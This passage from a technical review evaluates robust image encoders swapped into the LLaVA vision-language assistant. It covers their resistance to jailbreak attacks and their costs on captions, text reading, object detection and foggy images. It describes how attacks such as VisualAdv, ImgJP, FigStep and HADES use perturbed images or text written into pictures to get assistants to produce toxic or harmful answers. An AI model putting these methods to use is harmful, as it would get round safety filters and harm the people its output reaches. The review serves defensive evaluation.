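The results also differ by subject. With CLIP, the attack at 16/255 raised the number of harmful answers on identity from 4 to 10 out of 11, but on crime only from 1 to 2 out of 13. With FARE⁴, the total number of harmful answers rose by 8 between 16/255 and 64/255, and 6 of those were on identity. This pattern is expected, since the attack was optimised on derogatory sentences about groups. At 64/255, harmful answers on crime reached 9 of 13 with CLIP but only 2 of 13 with FARE⁴. An attack optimised on texts about crime might do better against both.

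Schlarmann and colleagues call their evaluation "preliminary" and warn that it "might overestimate robustness", since researchers are still developing better jailbreak attacks. The captioning tests support this warning. In those tests, an attack that broke the original CLIP still missed many harmful alterations for FARE⁴, and VisualAdv may do the same.

### Toxic language at three budgets

Malik and colleagues ran VisualAdv with about 1,200 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts, a dataset used to test whether language models produce toxic text. An automatic classifier, Detoxify, scored each output from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted outputs that scored above 0.5 as toxic. The table gives the number of outputs with at least one kind of toxic language.

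| Encoder | 16/255 | 64/255 | 128/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 573 | 503 | 541 |
| FARE⁴ | 274 | 299 | 626 |
| Sim-CLIP⁴ | 238 | 422 | 454 |

*Robust-LLaVA* (Malik, Shamshad and colleagues, 2025) had already published these counts, so the two papers count as one test. It gives the budget for the middle column as 128/255 in the main text but 64/255 in the appendix. The appendix is more likely to be right, because with its figure the counts for both robust encoders rise with the budget. The main text alone would suggest that FARE⁴ reduces toxic outputs by 40% at 128/255, where it probably gives no protection.

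It is also unclear whether this tested the simple swap. The researchers had retrained LLaVA around each encoder for their captioning tests, and they may have used those retrained assistants here.

At a perturbation budget of 16/255, FARE⁴ reduces the number of toxic outputs by about half and Sim-CLIP⁴ by slightly more. Both are clearly better than CLIP, but the difference of 36 outputs between them could be chance, since the margin of error for a difference is about 48 of the 1,200 prompts, or 4 percentage points. FARE⁴ does much better than Sim-CLIP⁴ at 64/255 and much worse at 128/255, so neither is the better defence at every budget.

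FARE⁴'s count at 128/255 is 85 higher than CLIP's, which is more than the margin but doesn't establish that FARE⁴ makes the assistant worse. CLIP's own count falls by 70, from 573 to 503, when the budget rises from 16/255 to 64/255. If the attacks start from the same picture, a perfect attack could not become weaker, because every image allowed at the smaller budget is also allowed at the larger one. The drop must then come mostly from the attack's failure to find the best image, and a similar failure at 128/255 could explain most of the difference between CLIP and FARE⁴. It is safer to conclude that FARE⁴ no longer protects the assistant at 128/255, since more than half of the outputs with FARE⁴ are toxic.

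The type of toxic language differs too. At 128/255, FARE⁴ produces more obscene outputs than CLIP (513 against 410) but fewer identity attacks (40 against 104). Between 16/255 and 64/255, FARE⁴'s total rises only from 274 to 299, but its identity attacks rise from 12 to 59, an early sign of failure that the total alone doesn't show. In the 40-prompt test, most of the additional harmful answers with FARE⁴ at 64/255 were also about identity.

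Malik and colleagues report no counts for an unaltered image, so their test can't show how much of the toxicity comes from the attack and how much from the language model itself. The prompts are toxic, and LLaVA would probably give toxic replies to some of them with any image. With FARE⁴, the attack at 16/255 would add only 44 toxic outputs if LLaVA already gave 230 without it, but 224 if LLaVA gave 50.

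### What a toxicity classifier misses

Detoxify rates the language of an answer, not whether the assistant complied with a harmful request. Clear, polite instructions for a serious crime may get a low score because they contain no insults or obscenity, while a string of swear words unrelated to the prompt can get a high one. In the test by Malik and colleagues, 443 of CLIP's 573 toxic outputs at 16/255 were obscene, so the count largely measures bad language.

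The 40-prompt test is more relevant to jailbreaks because its prompts include requests about crime and disinformation, but it is too small to measure moderate differences. A better test would use many such requests, check whether each answer helps the attacker, and include an unaltered image for comparison.

### Why protection fails at large budgets

FARE⁴'s training loss does not limit how far the encoder's output can move at budgets above 4/255, and 128/255 is 32 times as large. Some protection above 4/255 is still plausible, because an encoder trained to resist faint patterns may also resist somewhat stronger ones. In the 40-prompt test, FARE⁴ resisted attacks well at 32/255 but much less well at 64/255.

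A more basic problem is that an encoder must respond to visible differences between pictures to be useful. With perturbations of up to 64/255, an attacker can draw plainly visible shapes on a picture of a grey wall, and a useful encoder should pass these on to the language model. If the language model responds to them with harmful text, a more stable encoder can't prevent this without also ignoring visible details that it should detect.

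Training with a larger perturbation budget might extend the protection, but it would probably worsen performance on unaltered images, since LLaVA already captions them less well with FARE⁴ than with FARE².

If a defence works at 16/255 and fails at 128/255, users who attack their own assistant can use the larger budget. Protection at 16/255 is more useful against a third party who hides a jailbreak in a picture that other people will submit. It could also help if an operator rejects visibly distorted images, since attackers would then have to use a smaller budget.

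### Jailbreak images prepared on another model

Hossain and Imteaj tested an encoder they call Sim-CLIP+, whose published loss is the same as Sim-CLIP's. They put it into two versions of LLaVA, one with Vicuna-7B as its language model and the other with Llama-2-13B-Chat, which Meta had trained extensively to refuse harmful requests. They compared Sim-CLIP+⁴ with FARE⁴ and the original CLIP.

The VisualAdv images were prepared on the Llama-2 version of LLaVA, apparently with the original CLIP, and the images for a second attack, ImgJP, were prepared on MiniGPT-4. Neither set was optimised against the robust encoders, so this was largely a test of transferred attacks. In the captioning tests, images prepared on the original CLIP had hardly affected robust encoders.

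ImgJP optimises one image to make the assistant agree to harmful requests. Hossain and Imteaj paired the image with 25 harmful instructions, using a perturbation limit of 16/255, and counted the attack as successful if the assistant gave a relevant answer. With Llama-2, the success rate was 28.0% for CLIP, 18.3% for FARE⁴ and 15.0% for Sim-CLIP+⁴. With Vicuna, the rates were 34.0%, 24.0% and 19.3%. One instruction out of 25 is 4 percentage points, so Sim-CLIP+⁴ beats FARE⁴ by only about one instruction with either model, and both beat CLIP by only two to four.

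The VisualAdv test used 100 toxic prompts and measured offensive language instead of relevance. At a budget of 128/255, the Llama-2 version's average toxicity rate was 30.4% with CLIP, 15.2% with FARE⁴ and 14.2% with Sim-CLIP+⁴. FARE⁴ seems to protect well here at the same budget at which it failed in Malik and colleagues' test, probably because they optimised their images against FARE⁴ itself. The lower rates apply to attackers who reuse a jailbreak image made for an ordinary CLIP assistant, but not to those who have downloaded FARE⁴ and can optimise images against it.

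Hossain and Imteaj also report that at 16/255, FARE⁴ did worse than undefended CLIP in the Llama-2 version, with 21.0% against 20.8%. That difference is too small to be meaningful with 100 prompts, and the individual rates they list for CLIP average 21.4%, not 20.8%. They also list 48% of CLIP's outputs as having the attribute "toxicity" but only 43% as having at least one toxic attribute, which is impossible, so small differences in these results are not reliable.

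### Requests written into the picture

Some jailbreaks don't need small pixel changes. FigStep puts the harmful instruction in an image as text, where a filter that checks only the typed prompt won't find it. HADES also moves harmful words from the prompt into the image and adds a generated picture related to the request. Both have high success rates even against models with safety training, according to *Steering Multimodal Large Language Models Decoding for Context-Aware Safety* (2025).

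There is no particular reason to expect training against small perturbations to make an encoder resistant to these attacks, since the text is plainly visible and reading it is part of the encoder's normal function.

Two groups have tested robust encoders against HADES. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik and colleagues used 600 harmful instructions about violence, finance, privacy and animals. Hossain and Imteaj used instructions about violence and toxicity. Both groups used another model, Beaver-7B, to judge whether the answers were harmful. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded. For the 2024 test, the last column shows Sim-CLIP+⁴.

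| Test | CLIP | FARE⁴ | Sim-CLIP⁴ or Sim-CLIP+⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, average of four topics | 62.4 | 55.9 | 55.8 |
| 2024, Llama-2, violence | 84.0 | 74.5 | 64.1 |
| 2024, Llama-2, toxicity | 82.0 | 76.3 | 73.3 |
| 2024, Vicuna, violence | 96.0 | 77.0 | 72.3 |
| 2024, Vicuna, toxicity | 92.0 | 74.3 | 74.0 |

Robust encoders lower the success rate in every row, but more than half of the attacks still succeed. In the 2025 test, FARE⁴ lowered the rate by 6.5 percentage points, only slightly more than the margin of error of about 5.5 points for 600 instructions. The rate fell by about 10 points for requests about animals but by only 5 for violence, where 72.3% of attacks still succeeded. Assistants retrained around other robust encoders did somewhat better but were still far from safe.

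The improvements may be larger in the 2024 test because Hossain and Imteaj used the full version of HADES, which adds an optimised perturbation to the visible text and pictures. Malik and colleagues left the perturbation out. A robust encoder could cancel much of the perturbation's effect and still pass on the written request.

Part of the reduction may also occur because the assistant reads text in images less accurately. In tests by Schlarmann and colleagues, LLaVA was worse at reading text in unaltered images with FARE⁴ than with CLIP. An assistant that misreads a harmful request may give an irrelevant answer, which Hossain and Imteaj count as a failed attack. The same weakness would make it worse at reading a road sign or a medicine label. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask the assistant to copy out the text in each picture, then compare the encoders only on requests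 it had read correctly.

Hossain and Imteaj also tested JailGuard, a defence that leaves the original CLIP in place. It makes several altered versions of the input and checks how much the assistant's answers vary. HADES attacks succeeded against JailGuard 61.0% to 73.1% of the time. This was less often than against Sim-CLIP+⁴ in three of the four comparisons, although the difference was only about one percentage point in two of those three. Neither defence stopped half of the attacks. JailGuard needs extra computation because the assistant has to answer several versions of each request, whereas a swapped encoder adds almost none.

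## The cost on ordinary images: accuracy, hallucination and corruption

A robust encoder needs no more computation than the original CLIP, but it makes the assistant worse at ordinary tasks. With FARE⁴, LLaVA writes less accurate captions, misreads more text and misses more of the objects in a picture. The loss is small on general questions but large on written text and on photographs taken in fog. FARE², which was trained against perturbations half as large, loses about half as much on captions and questions.

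### Captions and questions

Schlarmann and colleagues measured clean scores for the two assistants they attacked and for the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA, which they did not attack because of the compute required. The table gives each assistant's score with the original CLIP and the percentage of that score lost with each replacement.

| Assistant and dataset | Score with CLIP | FARE² | FARE⁴ | TeCoA² | TeCoA⁴ |
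|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-7B, COCO | 115.5 | 5% | 11% | 15% | 24% |
| LLaVA-7B, Flickr30k | 77.5 | 8% | 21% | 26% | 37% |
| LLaVA-7B, TextVQA | 37.1 | 14% | 26% | 35% | 44% |
| LLaVA-7B, VQAv2 | 74.5 | 4% | 8% | 10% | 15% |
| LLaVA-13B, COCO | 119.1 | 6% | 15% | 17% | 26% |
| LLaVA-13B, Flickr30k | 77.4 | 8% | 20% | 25% | 37% |
| LLaVA-13B, TextVQA | 39.1 | 14% | 26% | 35% | 44% |
| LLaVA-13B, VQAv2 | 75.5 | 4% | 8% | 10% | 15% |
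| OpenFlamingo, COCO | 79.7 | 1% | 7% | 8% | 16% |
| OpenFlamingo, Flickr30k | 60.1 | 4% | 14% | 18% | 32% |
| OpenFlamingo, TextVQA | 23.8 | 9% | 22% | 30% | 35% |
| OpenFlamingo, VQAv2 | 48.5 | 3% | 5% | 5% | 8% |

Every assistant loses the most accuracy on TextVQA, which requires reading words in images. Adversarial training teaches an encoder to ignore small changes in pixel values, so it may discard some of the detail in the thin strokes that distinguish one letter from another. Another possible reason is that the training images come from ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show objects and animals.

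The loss on VQAv2 is small partly because LLaVA can guess some answers correctly without the image. If it could answer 40% of the questions this way, only the other 34.5 points of its score would depend on the encoder. The 6.2 points it loses with FARE⁴ would be 18% of those points, compared with 8% of its total score.

A larger language model does not make up for the loss. Moving from 7 to 13 billion parameters raises LLaVA's COCO score from 115.5 to 119.1 with the original CLIP, but lowers it from 102.4 to 101.4 with FARE⁴. On TextVQA, the larger LLaVA with FARE⁴ scores 29.0, while the smaller one with the original CLIP scores 37.1.

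Doubling the size of the attacks used in training roughly doubles FARE's loss in LLaVA. The training method matters even more. FARE⁴ loses less than TeCoA² on all four datasets in both versions of LLaVA, although it was trained against attacks twice as large. This is to be expected, since TeCoA² moves the vectors for clean images much further from CLIP's than FARE⁴ does. AdPO⁴, the encoder trained on an assistant's answers, loses even less on COCO, about 5%.

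Some of the lost points are details that a user might not miss. LLaVA described one photograph as a yellow and blue train on the tracks when it used CLIP, but as just a yellow train when it used FARE⁴. Other changes matter more. Two horses in the snow became one horse with FARE⁴, and a picture that LLaVA with CLIP described as a group of people in a boat on a river became a group pulling a sled with a dog in the back.

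### How common attacks must be for the swap to pay

The clean and attacked scores together show when a swap improves the average caption. Let p be the share of images that someone has attacked at 4/255. LLaVA-7B's expected COCO score is then 115.5(1 − p) + 3.1p with CLIP and 109.9(1 − p) + 31.0p with FARE². The two are equal when

$$5.6\,(1-p) = 27.9\,p, \qquad p = \frac{5.6}{33.5} \approx 0.17$$

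FARE² gives better captions than CLIP on average only if more than one image in six is adversarial. For FARE⁴, the threshold is about one in four. FARE⁴ gives better captions than FARE² only if more than 43% of the images are adversarial.

Few assistants face attacks that often, so a better argument for the swap than average caption quality is that some wrong answers do far more harm than others. An operator may accept slightly vaguer captions on every ordinary picture to prevent a single altered one from making the assistant send an email to an attacker. Schlarmann and colleagues observe that most users will not give up normal performance for robustness, and they call their encoders "a felicitous choice" for that reason. That description is reasonable for FARE² on captions and general questions, but harder to defend for FARE⁴ in an assistant that has to read labels, signs or documents.

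### Image resolution

Schlarmann and colleagues trained their encoders on smaller images than LLaVA-1.5 normally takes. The lower resolution makes small print harder to read, which could explain some of the loss on TextVQA, but it would affect the original CLIP as well as the replacements, and results at the higher resolution show a similar loss.

In the 2026 tests by Malik and colleagues, which used the higher resolution, LLaVA scored 42.9 on TextVQA with CLIP and 31.0 with FARE⁴, a loss of 28%. The losses on COCO and Flickr30k were 10% and 16%. In their earlier paper, the team measured 44.1 and 33.4 on TextVQA, a loss of 24%, even though they had retrained LLaVA around each encoder, which should have helped. Since the loss remained, it probably comes from details missing from FARE⁴'s vectors, and not only from a mismatch between those vectors and the connector.

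Sim-CLIP⁴ did worse on TextVQA, scoring 24.9. Both papers report this score, but the scores for CLIP and FARE⁴ changed when the researchers trained the language model differently, so the exact gap between Sim-CLIP⁴ and FARE⁴ is uncertain. Sim-CLIP⁴'s loss of more than 40% is still inconsistent with the claim that Sim-CLIP does not reduce performance on clean images, which was based on captioning scores from its developers.

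### Conflicting caption scores

In the supplement to SLADE, Hossain and Imteaj report that LLaVA-13B writes better captions with FARE² than with the original CLIP. The original study found the opposite. The table compares the clean COCO scores from the two studies.

| Encoder | Original study | SLADE supplement | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 119.1 | 125.9 | +6.8 |
| FARE² | 111.9 | 128.5 | +16.6 |
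| FARE⁴ | 101.4 | 124.4 | +23.0 |
| TeCoA² | 99.4 | 120.6 | +21.2 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 88.2 | 115.3 | +27.1 |

In the supplement, FARE² leads CLIP by 2.6 points. Hossain and Imteaj used 500 COCO images in their smaller experiments, while the clean scores in the original study cover all available images. If the supplement's clean scores also come from 500 images, a lead this small could easily be due to chance.

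The encoders that did worst in the original study generally gain the most, so neither chance nor an easier selection of images explains the rest of the table. A difference in resolution is also unlikely to be the cause. The supplement doesn't state the resolution, but FARE⁴ still scored 12.6 points below CLIP on COCO when Malik and colleagues used the higher resolution.

The pattern would make sense if the replacement encoders in the supplement were closer to the original CLIP than the published ones, for example because they were trained for less time, but the supplement doesn't confirm this. Malik and colleagues found losses on COCO that agree with those in the original study, so the original study is the better guide to how much performance is lost by swapping encoders.

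Even in the supplement's results, FARE² lowered LLaVA-13B's accuracy. It fell from 61.3% to 58.3% on OKVQA, whose questions need outside knowledge, and from 43.3% to 40.3% on VizWiz, where blind people ask about their own photographs.

### Science questions

Schlarmann and colleagues also tested LLaVA on ScienceQA, a collection of school science questions, using about 10,000 questions that come with an image and an explanation of the relevant concept. LLaVA answered 64.5% correctly with CLIP, 63.4% with FARE², 62.3% with FARE⁴, 61.1% with TeCoA² and 59.9% with TeCoA⁴. The 2.2-point difference between CLIP and FARE⁴ is small, but probably real given the number of questions.

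Robust CLIP concludes that FARE does not harm the assistant's ability to reason. The ScienceQA result is consistent with this, but the test is not very sensitive to the encoder. With TeCoA⁴, LLaVA loses 24% of its caption score on COCO and 44% of its accuracy on TextVQA, but only 7% of its accuracy on ScienceQA. The language model can probably answer many ScienceQA questions from the explanation and the possible answers without seeing the picture clearly. A test of reasoning about images would need questions that are hard to answer from the text alone.

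### Image classification

Classification tests need no language model and show which kinds of images an encoder handles badly. The table gives the percentage of clean images that each encoder classified correctly in tests by Schlarmann and colleagues. The average covers 13 datasets and leaves out ImageNet, which supplied the training images.

| Dataset | CLIP | FARE² | FARE⁴ | TeCoA² | TeCoA⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
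| ImageNet | 74.9 | 74.2 | 70.4 | 80.2 | 75.2 |
| CalTech (common objects) | 83.3 | 84.8 | 84.7 | 80.7 | 78.4 |
| Oxford Pets (breeds) | 93.2 | 91.1 | 87.1 | 80.0 | 76.1 |
| Stanford Cars (models) | 77.9 | 70.5 | 63.8 | 50.1 | 37.9 |
| Flowers (species) | 79.2 | 70.6 | 58.1 | 51.8 | 38.4 |
| CIFAR-10 (tiny images) | 95.2 | 89.5 | 77.7 | 87.5 | 79.6 |
| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 62.6 | 25.4 | 18.3 | 26.1 | 22.5 |
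| Average of 13 | 73.1 | 67.0 | 61.1 | 60.0 | 54.2 |

FARE⁴ is on average 12 points less accurate than CLIP, but the gap varies widely between datasets. It does slightly better than CLIP on common objects, but loses 14 points on car models and 21 on flower species, where the classes differ in small details. On EuroSAT, which has ten types of land use, accuracy falls from 62.6% to 18.3%, and random guessing would give about 10%. EuroSAT accounts for more than a quarter of FARE⁴'s average loss.

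All four robust encoders fail on EuroSAT, including the two trained at 2/255. Hossain and Imteaj found the same in their own tests, where CLIP classified 51.3% of the satellite images correctly and the six robust encoders classified 23.4% to 26.7% correctly. ImageNet has few pictures that look like satellite images, so FARE's training does little to keep the encoder's vectors for them from changing. Types of land, such as pasture and cropland, may also differ mainly in faint texture, which a robust encoder is likely to ignore.

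COCO and Flickr30k consist of everyday photographs, so good caption scores on them do not show that a replacement encoder is safe to use on specialised images. An operator who wants an assistant for satellite pictures, medical scans or microscope slides should test the encoder on such images first.

TeCoA's results on ImageNet show how misleading a single dataset can be. TeCoA² beats the original CLIP by 5 points there because it was trained with ImageNet's labels, but it loses 28 points on car models. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, try to combine TeCoA's strength on known classes with FARE's on new ones. They train two encoders side by side, one with each loss. An extra term in each loss rewards the two for agreeing on clean images. After every step, the weights of a third encoder move a little towards a weighted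 average of the two:

$$\theta \leftarrow \beta\,\theta + (1-\beta)\,[\gamma\,\theta_{\text{TeCoA}} + (1-\gamma)\,\theta_{\text{FARE}}]$$

Here β sets how slowly the third encoder changes, and γ sets how much weight TeCoA gets. Nguyen and colleagues report that the combined encoder outperforms the other two in classification and vision-language tasks. The TeCoA half may be a weakness when the encoder is swapped into a finished assistant without other changes, because the assistant's connector depends on the length of the vectors, which neither TeCoA's loss nor the agreement terms fix.

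### Missed and invented objects

POPE's three sets of questions differ only in which absent objects they ask about. If a photograph shows plates and glasses but no fork or people, the random set might ask about a giraffe, the popular set about a person (because people appear in many COCO images), and the adversarial set about a fork (because forks often appear with plates). The table gives the F1 scores that Schlarmann and colleagues measured for LLaVA-7B.

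| Encoder | Adversarial | Popular | Random | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 82.6 | 85.1 | 85.9 | 84.5 |
| FARE² | 78.6 | 81.5 | 82.2 | 80.8 |
| FARE⁴ | 74.0 | 77.0 | 77.8 | 76.3 |
| TeCoA² | 74.0 | 76.5 | 77.3 | 75.9 |
| TeCoA⁴ | 70.2 | 73.0 | 73.3 | 72.2 |

The "lower hallucination rate of LLaVA" that Schlarmann and colleagues list among FARE's benefits in their introduction holds only in comparison with TeCoA. FARE⁴ scores 4 points higher than TeCoA⁴ but 8 points lower than the original CLIP, which has the best score on every set. Someone who replaces CLIP with FARE⁴ should expect more wrong answers about which objects are in a picture.

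Malik and colleagues found nearly the same in 2026 with images of 336 by 336 pixels. The mean F1 score was 86.4 for CLIP, 77.1 for FARE⁴ and 74.3 for Sim-CLIP⁴. It is unclear whether they simply swapped the encoder for this test or used the assistants they had trained around each encoder. Higher resolution may explain why CLIP did a little better than in the first study. *What Makes LVLMs Hallucinate Less?* (2026) compared the two resolutions in LLaVA-1.5-7B on another hallucination test and found gains of 1.2 and 3.1 points with the larger images. But the gap between CLIP and FARE⁴ was no smaller in Malik's study, at 9.3 points compared with 8.2 in the first.

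An F1 score falls when an assistant reports objects that are not there, and also when it overlooks objects that are. Only the first is hallucination in the ordinary sense. Malik and colleagues also published accuracy figures, and these make it possible to separate the two kinds of mistake. Let r be the share of present objects that get a "yes" and f the share of absent objects that wrongly get one. If half of the questions concern present objects, the accuracy A and the F1 score F are

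$$A = \frac{r + 1 - f}{2}, \qquad F = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}$$

Solving these two equations gives

$$r = \frac{F\,(1-A)}{1-F}, \qquad f = r + 1 - 2A$$

For FARE⁴ on the adversarial set, F is 0.754 and A is 0.786, which gives r ≈ 0.66 and f ≈ 0.09. The table shows the results of the same calculation for the other encoders and the popular set.

| Encoder and set | F1 | Accuracy | Present objects found | Absent objects reported |
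|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, adversarial | 84.9 | 85.8 | 80% | 8% |
| FARE⁴, adversarial | 75.4 | 78.6 | 66% | 9% |
| Sim-CLIP⁴, adversarial | 72.7 | 76.6 | 62% | 9% |
| CLIP, popular | 86.4 | 87.4 | 80% | 5% |
| FARE⁴, popular | 77.2 | 80.6 | 66% | 5% |

The loss comes almost entirely from missed objects. With CLIP, LLaVA overlooks 20 out of every 100 objects that are present, and with FARE⁴ it overlooks 34. It reports absent objects about as often with either encoder. As a check on the calculation, r is the same for the adversarial and popular sets, as it should be, because they share their questions about present objects.

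The first study has no accuracy figures, but its F1 scores fit this explanation. With FARE⁴, LLaVA loses 8.6 points on the adversarial set and almost as many, 8.1, on the random set. The gap would probably be larger if FARE⁴ made LLaVA more inclined to invent plausible objects. One of the study's examples of hallucination is also a missed object, in which LLaVA with TeCoA⁴ answers that there are no people in a photograph that clearly shows many.

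Swapping in a robust encoder makes LLaVA miss more objects, but on POPE it does not make the model noticeably more likely to report objects that are not there, so "hallucination" is a poor name for this result. Which error is worse depends on the use. A missed object matters more when a blind user asks whether there is a car in the road, and an invented one matters more when someone uses an assistant to sort evidence.

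Newer assistants start with a different balance of errors from LLaVA's: they report objects that are absent more often than they miss objects that are present. *SAVAA* (2026), a study of a method for reducing hallucination, gives POPE results averaged over three collections of images. On the popular set, Qwen3-VL-8B found 91% of the objects that were present, but only 87% of its "yes" answers were correct. For InternVL3.5-8B, the figures were 93% and 78%. The size of LLaVA's loss with FARE⁴ is therefore an uncertain guide to how changing the encoder would affect these assistants.

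### What yes-or-no questions leave out

In POPE, the assistant only has to confirm or deny that a named object is in the image. In a caption, it has to choose which objects to mention, so an encoder that makes it overlook one object may lead it to mention another in its place. Schlarmann and colleagues publish examples of this on unaltered images. LLaVA with CLIP described a person wearing gloves and holding a vial of liquid, but with FARE⁴ it described the person as holding a box. In another image, a pink hat became a pink mitten.

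A substitution like this is both a missed object and an invented one. POPE would count the missed vial if it included a question about a vial, but it would detect the invented box only if it happened to include a question about a box. LLaVA could therefore invent more objects in its captions without doing worse on POPE's questions about absent objects. A dozen published examples are too few to estimate how often this happens. The falling caption scores cannot show it either, because CIDEr penalises vague captions as well as false ones.

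For this reason, hallucination researchers usually add other tests, such as CHAIR, an older method that counts invented objects in captions. *Attention-space Contrastive Guidance for Efficient Hallucination Mitigation in LVLMs* (2026) runs CHAIR with two limits on caption length, so that a method cannot appear to reduce hallucination just by shortening captions. The same paper uses MMHal-Bench to test for mistakes about attributes, such as an object's colour. POPE has no questions about attributes, numbers or positions. Schlarmann and colleagues tested hallucination only with POPE, as did Malik and colleagues, so the effect of FARE⁴ on these other mistakes is still largely unmeasured.

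### Fog, blur, noise and compression

Ordinary images are often damaged without an attack, such as when a camera moves, fog reduces the contrast, or a website compresses a photograph. A robust encoder handles most kinds of such damage poorly, even though it was trained on altered images.

Malik and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption to COCO images and to the images for two sets of questions, each at five levels of severity. They report the percentage of its score that an assistant loses between the mildest level and the severest:

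$$\text{drop} = \frac{S_1 - S_5}{S_1} \times 100$$

The table gives this drop for ten of the types and the average over all 15.

| Corruption | COCO: CLIP | COCO: FARE⁴ | COCO: Sim-CLIP⁴ | VQAv2: CLIP | VQAv2: FARE⁴ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low contrast | 31% | 94% | 96% | 13% | 31% |
| Fog | 14% | 84% | 82% | 8% | 21% |
| Defocus blur | 27% | 61% | 60% | 15% | 20% |
| Motion blur | 22% | 61% | 59% | 13% | 22% |
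| Gaussian noise | 34% | 56% | 49% | 19% | 24% |
| Snow | 14% | 50% | 48% | 7% | 19% |
| Elastic distortion | 34% | 33% | 31% | 15% | 16% |
| Brightness | 4% | 20% | 16% | 3% | 9% |
| Pixelation | 8% | 14% | 13% | 5% | 6% |
| JPEG compression | 11% | 8% | 7% | 10% | 2% |
| Average of all 15 | 24% | 52% | 49% | 13% | 18% |

On COCO, FARE⁴ loses more than CLIP under 13 of the 15 corruptions, with the largest differences for fog and low contrast. The formula measures loss from the mildest corruption rather than from the clean image, so it omits any loss at that mildest level. Even if the mildest fog did no harm, LLaVA's COCO score in the most severe fog would be about 17 with FARE⁴ and 104 with CLIP, based on the team's clean scores of 108.7 and 121.3. Dense fog would then do about as much damage to LLaVA with FARE⁴ as the multi-stage attack at 8/255, which reduced its score to 17.9.

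The training method probably explains this weakness. Fog and low contrast bring pixel values closer together. The edge of a car might differ from the road behind it by 40 brightness steps in clear weather but only 4 in dense fog. FARE⁴ was trained to give almost the same output when every pixel value changes by up to 4 steps, so it may ignore the faint edge. CLIP had no such training and can still use it. Two encoders with their own adversarial pretraining, AdvXL-G and AdvXLCLIP-L, also lose about 95% of their COCO scores at low contrast, so the weakness seems to come from adversarial training in general rather than FARE's particular loss.

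The same reasoning explains the result for JPEG compression, which mostly makes small changes to many pixels, as the training attacks do. Between the mildest and the severest compression, LLaVA loses 8% of its COCO score with FARE⁴ and 11% with CLIP. On VQAv2, it loses 2% with FARE⁴ and 10% with CLIP. But FARE⁴ starts from a lower score, so if mild compression does no harm, LLaVA would still score about 100 on heavily compressed COCO images with FARE⁴, compared with 108 with CLIP.

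Heavy noise also changes many pixels, but by much more than 4 steps, and FARE⁴ again does worse than CLIP. Resistance to small changes chosen by an attacker does not protect against large random ones. The drops are smaller on VQAv2 than on COCO for almost every corruption, probably in part because an assistant can still guess some answers when it can hardly see the picture.

As with POPE, these assistants may have been trained around each encoder. If so, simply swapping the encoder would probably do no better. Bad weather affects outdoor cameras much more often than attacks do, so on this evidence FARE⁴ would be a poor choice for them.

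The caption scores do not show whether LLaVA describes a foggy picture vaguely or falsely. *ClipTTT* (2026), which studies a method for adapting assistants to damaged images, uses CHAIR to count invented objects in captions of images at the most severe level of corruption. The same count for LLaVA with CLIP and with FARE⁴ would show which it does with each encoder.

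## Retraining the assistant around a robust encoder

FARE⁴ makes LLaVA worse at reading, finding objects and handling foggy images, and a strong attack at 8/255 still ruins most of its captions. Another approach is to train the connector and language model on the outputs of a new encoder, so the encoder doesn't have to fit a finished assistant. Researchers use an encoder trained on attacked images for much longer than FARE⁴. The retrained assistant resists attacks far better than LLaVA with FARE⁴ and usually does better on clean images too. Most of the gain comes from the encoder, which takes hundreds of times as much compute to train as FARE.

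### The objection to staying close to CLIP

Malik and colleagues argue in *Robust-LLaVA* (2025) that FARE and similar methods limit their own robustness. If CLIP's vectors depend partly on faint patterns that attackers can exploit, a swapped-in encoder that has to reproduce those vectors can't ignore the patterns. They add that FARE trains for only two passes over ImageNet to preserve what CLIP has learned, which leaves little time to learn robustness.

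There are practical reasons to swap in the robust encoder without retraining the assistant. Retraining LLaVA-1.5 takes little computing, but a larger assistant needs far more. An operator who downloaded a finished assistant may not have its training data. Retraining can also change how the assistant answers questions that involve no attack, so the developer would have to repeat earlier quality and safety tests.

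The objection combines two possible causes: the need to stay close to CLIP and the short training on one collection of photographs. The losses of TeCoA and Sim-CLIP have no term that keeps their vectors close to CLIP's, yet neither encoder is clearly more robust than FARE⁴. Removing the constraint therefore seems to add little robustness unless the training also changes.

### Adversarial pretraining on images from the web

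The AdvXL encoders go through two stages of adversarial training. The first resembles CLIP's original training, but it uses attacked images and keeps CLIP's text network frozen. The training data are web collections with around a billion captioned images. The attack alters each image so that it no longer matches its caption, and the encoder learns to match them anyway. The second stage is adversarial fine-tuning on ImageNet's class labels with a perturbation budget of 4/255.

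AdvXL-H has 632 million parameters and AdvXL-G about a billion, compared with 304 million for the CLIP encoder in LLaVA. Two variants, AdvXLCLIP-L and AdvXLCLIP-H, skip the ImageNet stage. AdvXLCLIP-L has the same architecture and size as LLaVA's CLIP encoder, so any advantage it has over FARE⁴ can't come from a larger network.

### A cheap test before retraining

To avoid retraining an assistant around every candidate, Malik and colleagues first check whether a single matrix can translate an encoder's vectors into CLIP's. They freeze both encoders and choose the matrix W that minimises

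$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i=1}^{B}\Big(1-\cos\big(\phi_c(x_i),\,W\phi_r(x_i)\big)\Big)$$

where φ_c is CLIP's image network, φ_r the robust encoder and x_1 to x_B a batch of ImageNet images. (Their step-by-step algorithm uses squared distance instead of cosine similarity.) Suppose the robust encoder always gives CLIP's two numbers in reverse order, so that CLIP's (3, 4) becomes (4, 3). A matrix that exchanges the numbers recovers CLIP's vector exactly. But if the encoder gives the same vector for a finch and a sparrow, no matrix can separate them.

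*Robust-LLaVA* then classifies images by comparing the translated vectors with CLIP's text vectors, while attacking the images with ten steps of PGD at 1/255. An encoder that does well must have preserved the distinctions that CLIP's texts describe, even under attack. AdvXL-H and AdvXL-G classified between 40% and 85% of attacked images correctly, depending on the dataset. Two smaller encoders, trained adversarially only on ImageNet, stayed below 60% on every dataset.

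The test ranked the encoders correctly. In LLaVA, both AdvXL encoders did much better than ViT-B/16 (AT), a smaller encoder trained only on ImageNet. ViT-B/16 (AT) averaged 54.3 on clean captions and 7.3 under the multi-stage attack at 8/255. But three encoders are weak evidence that the test predicts performance in general, especially because the two that passed were also the largest and were trained on the most data.

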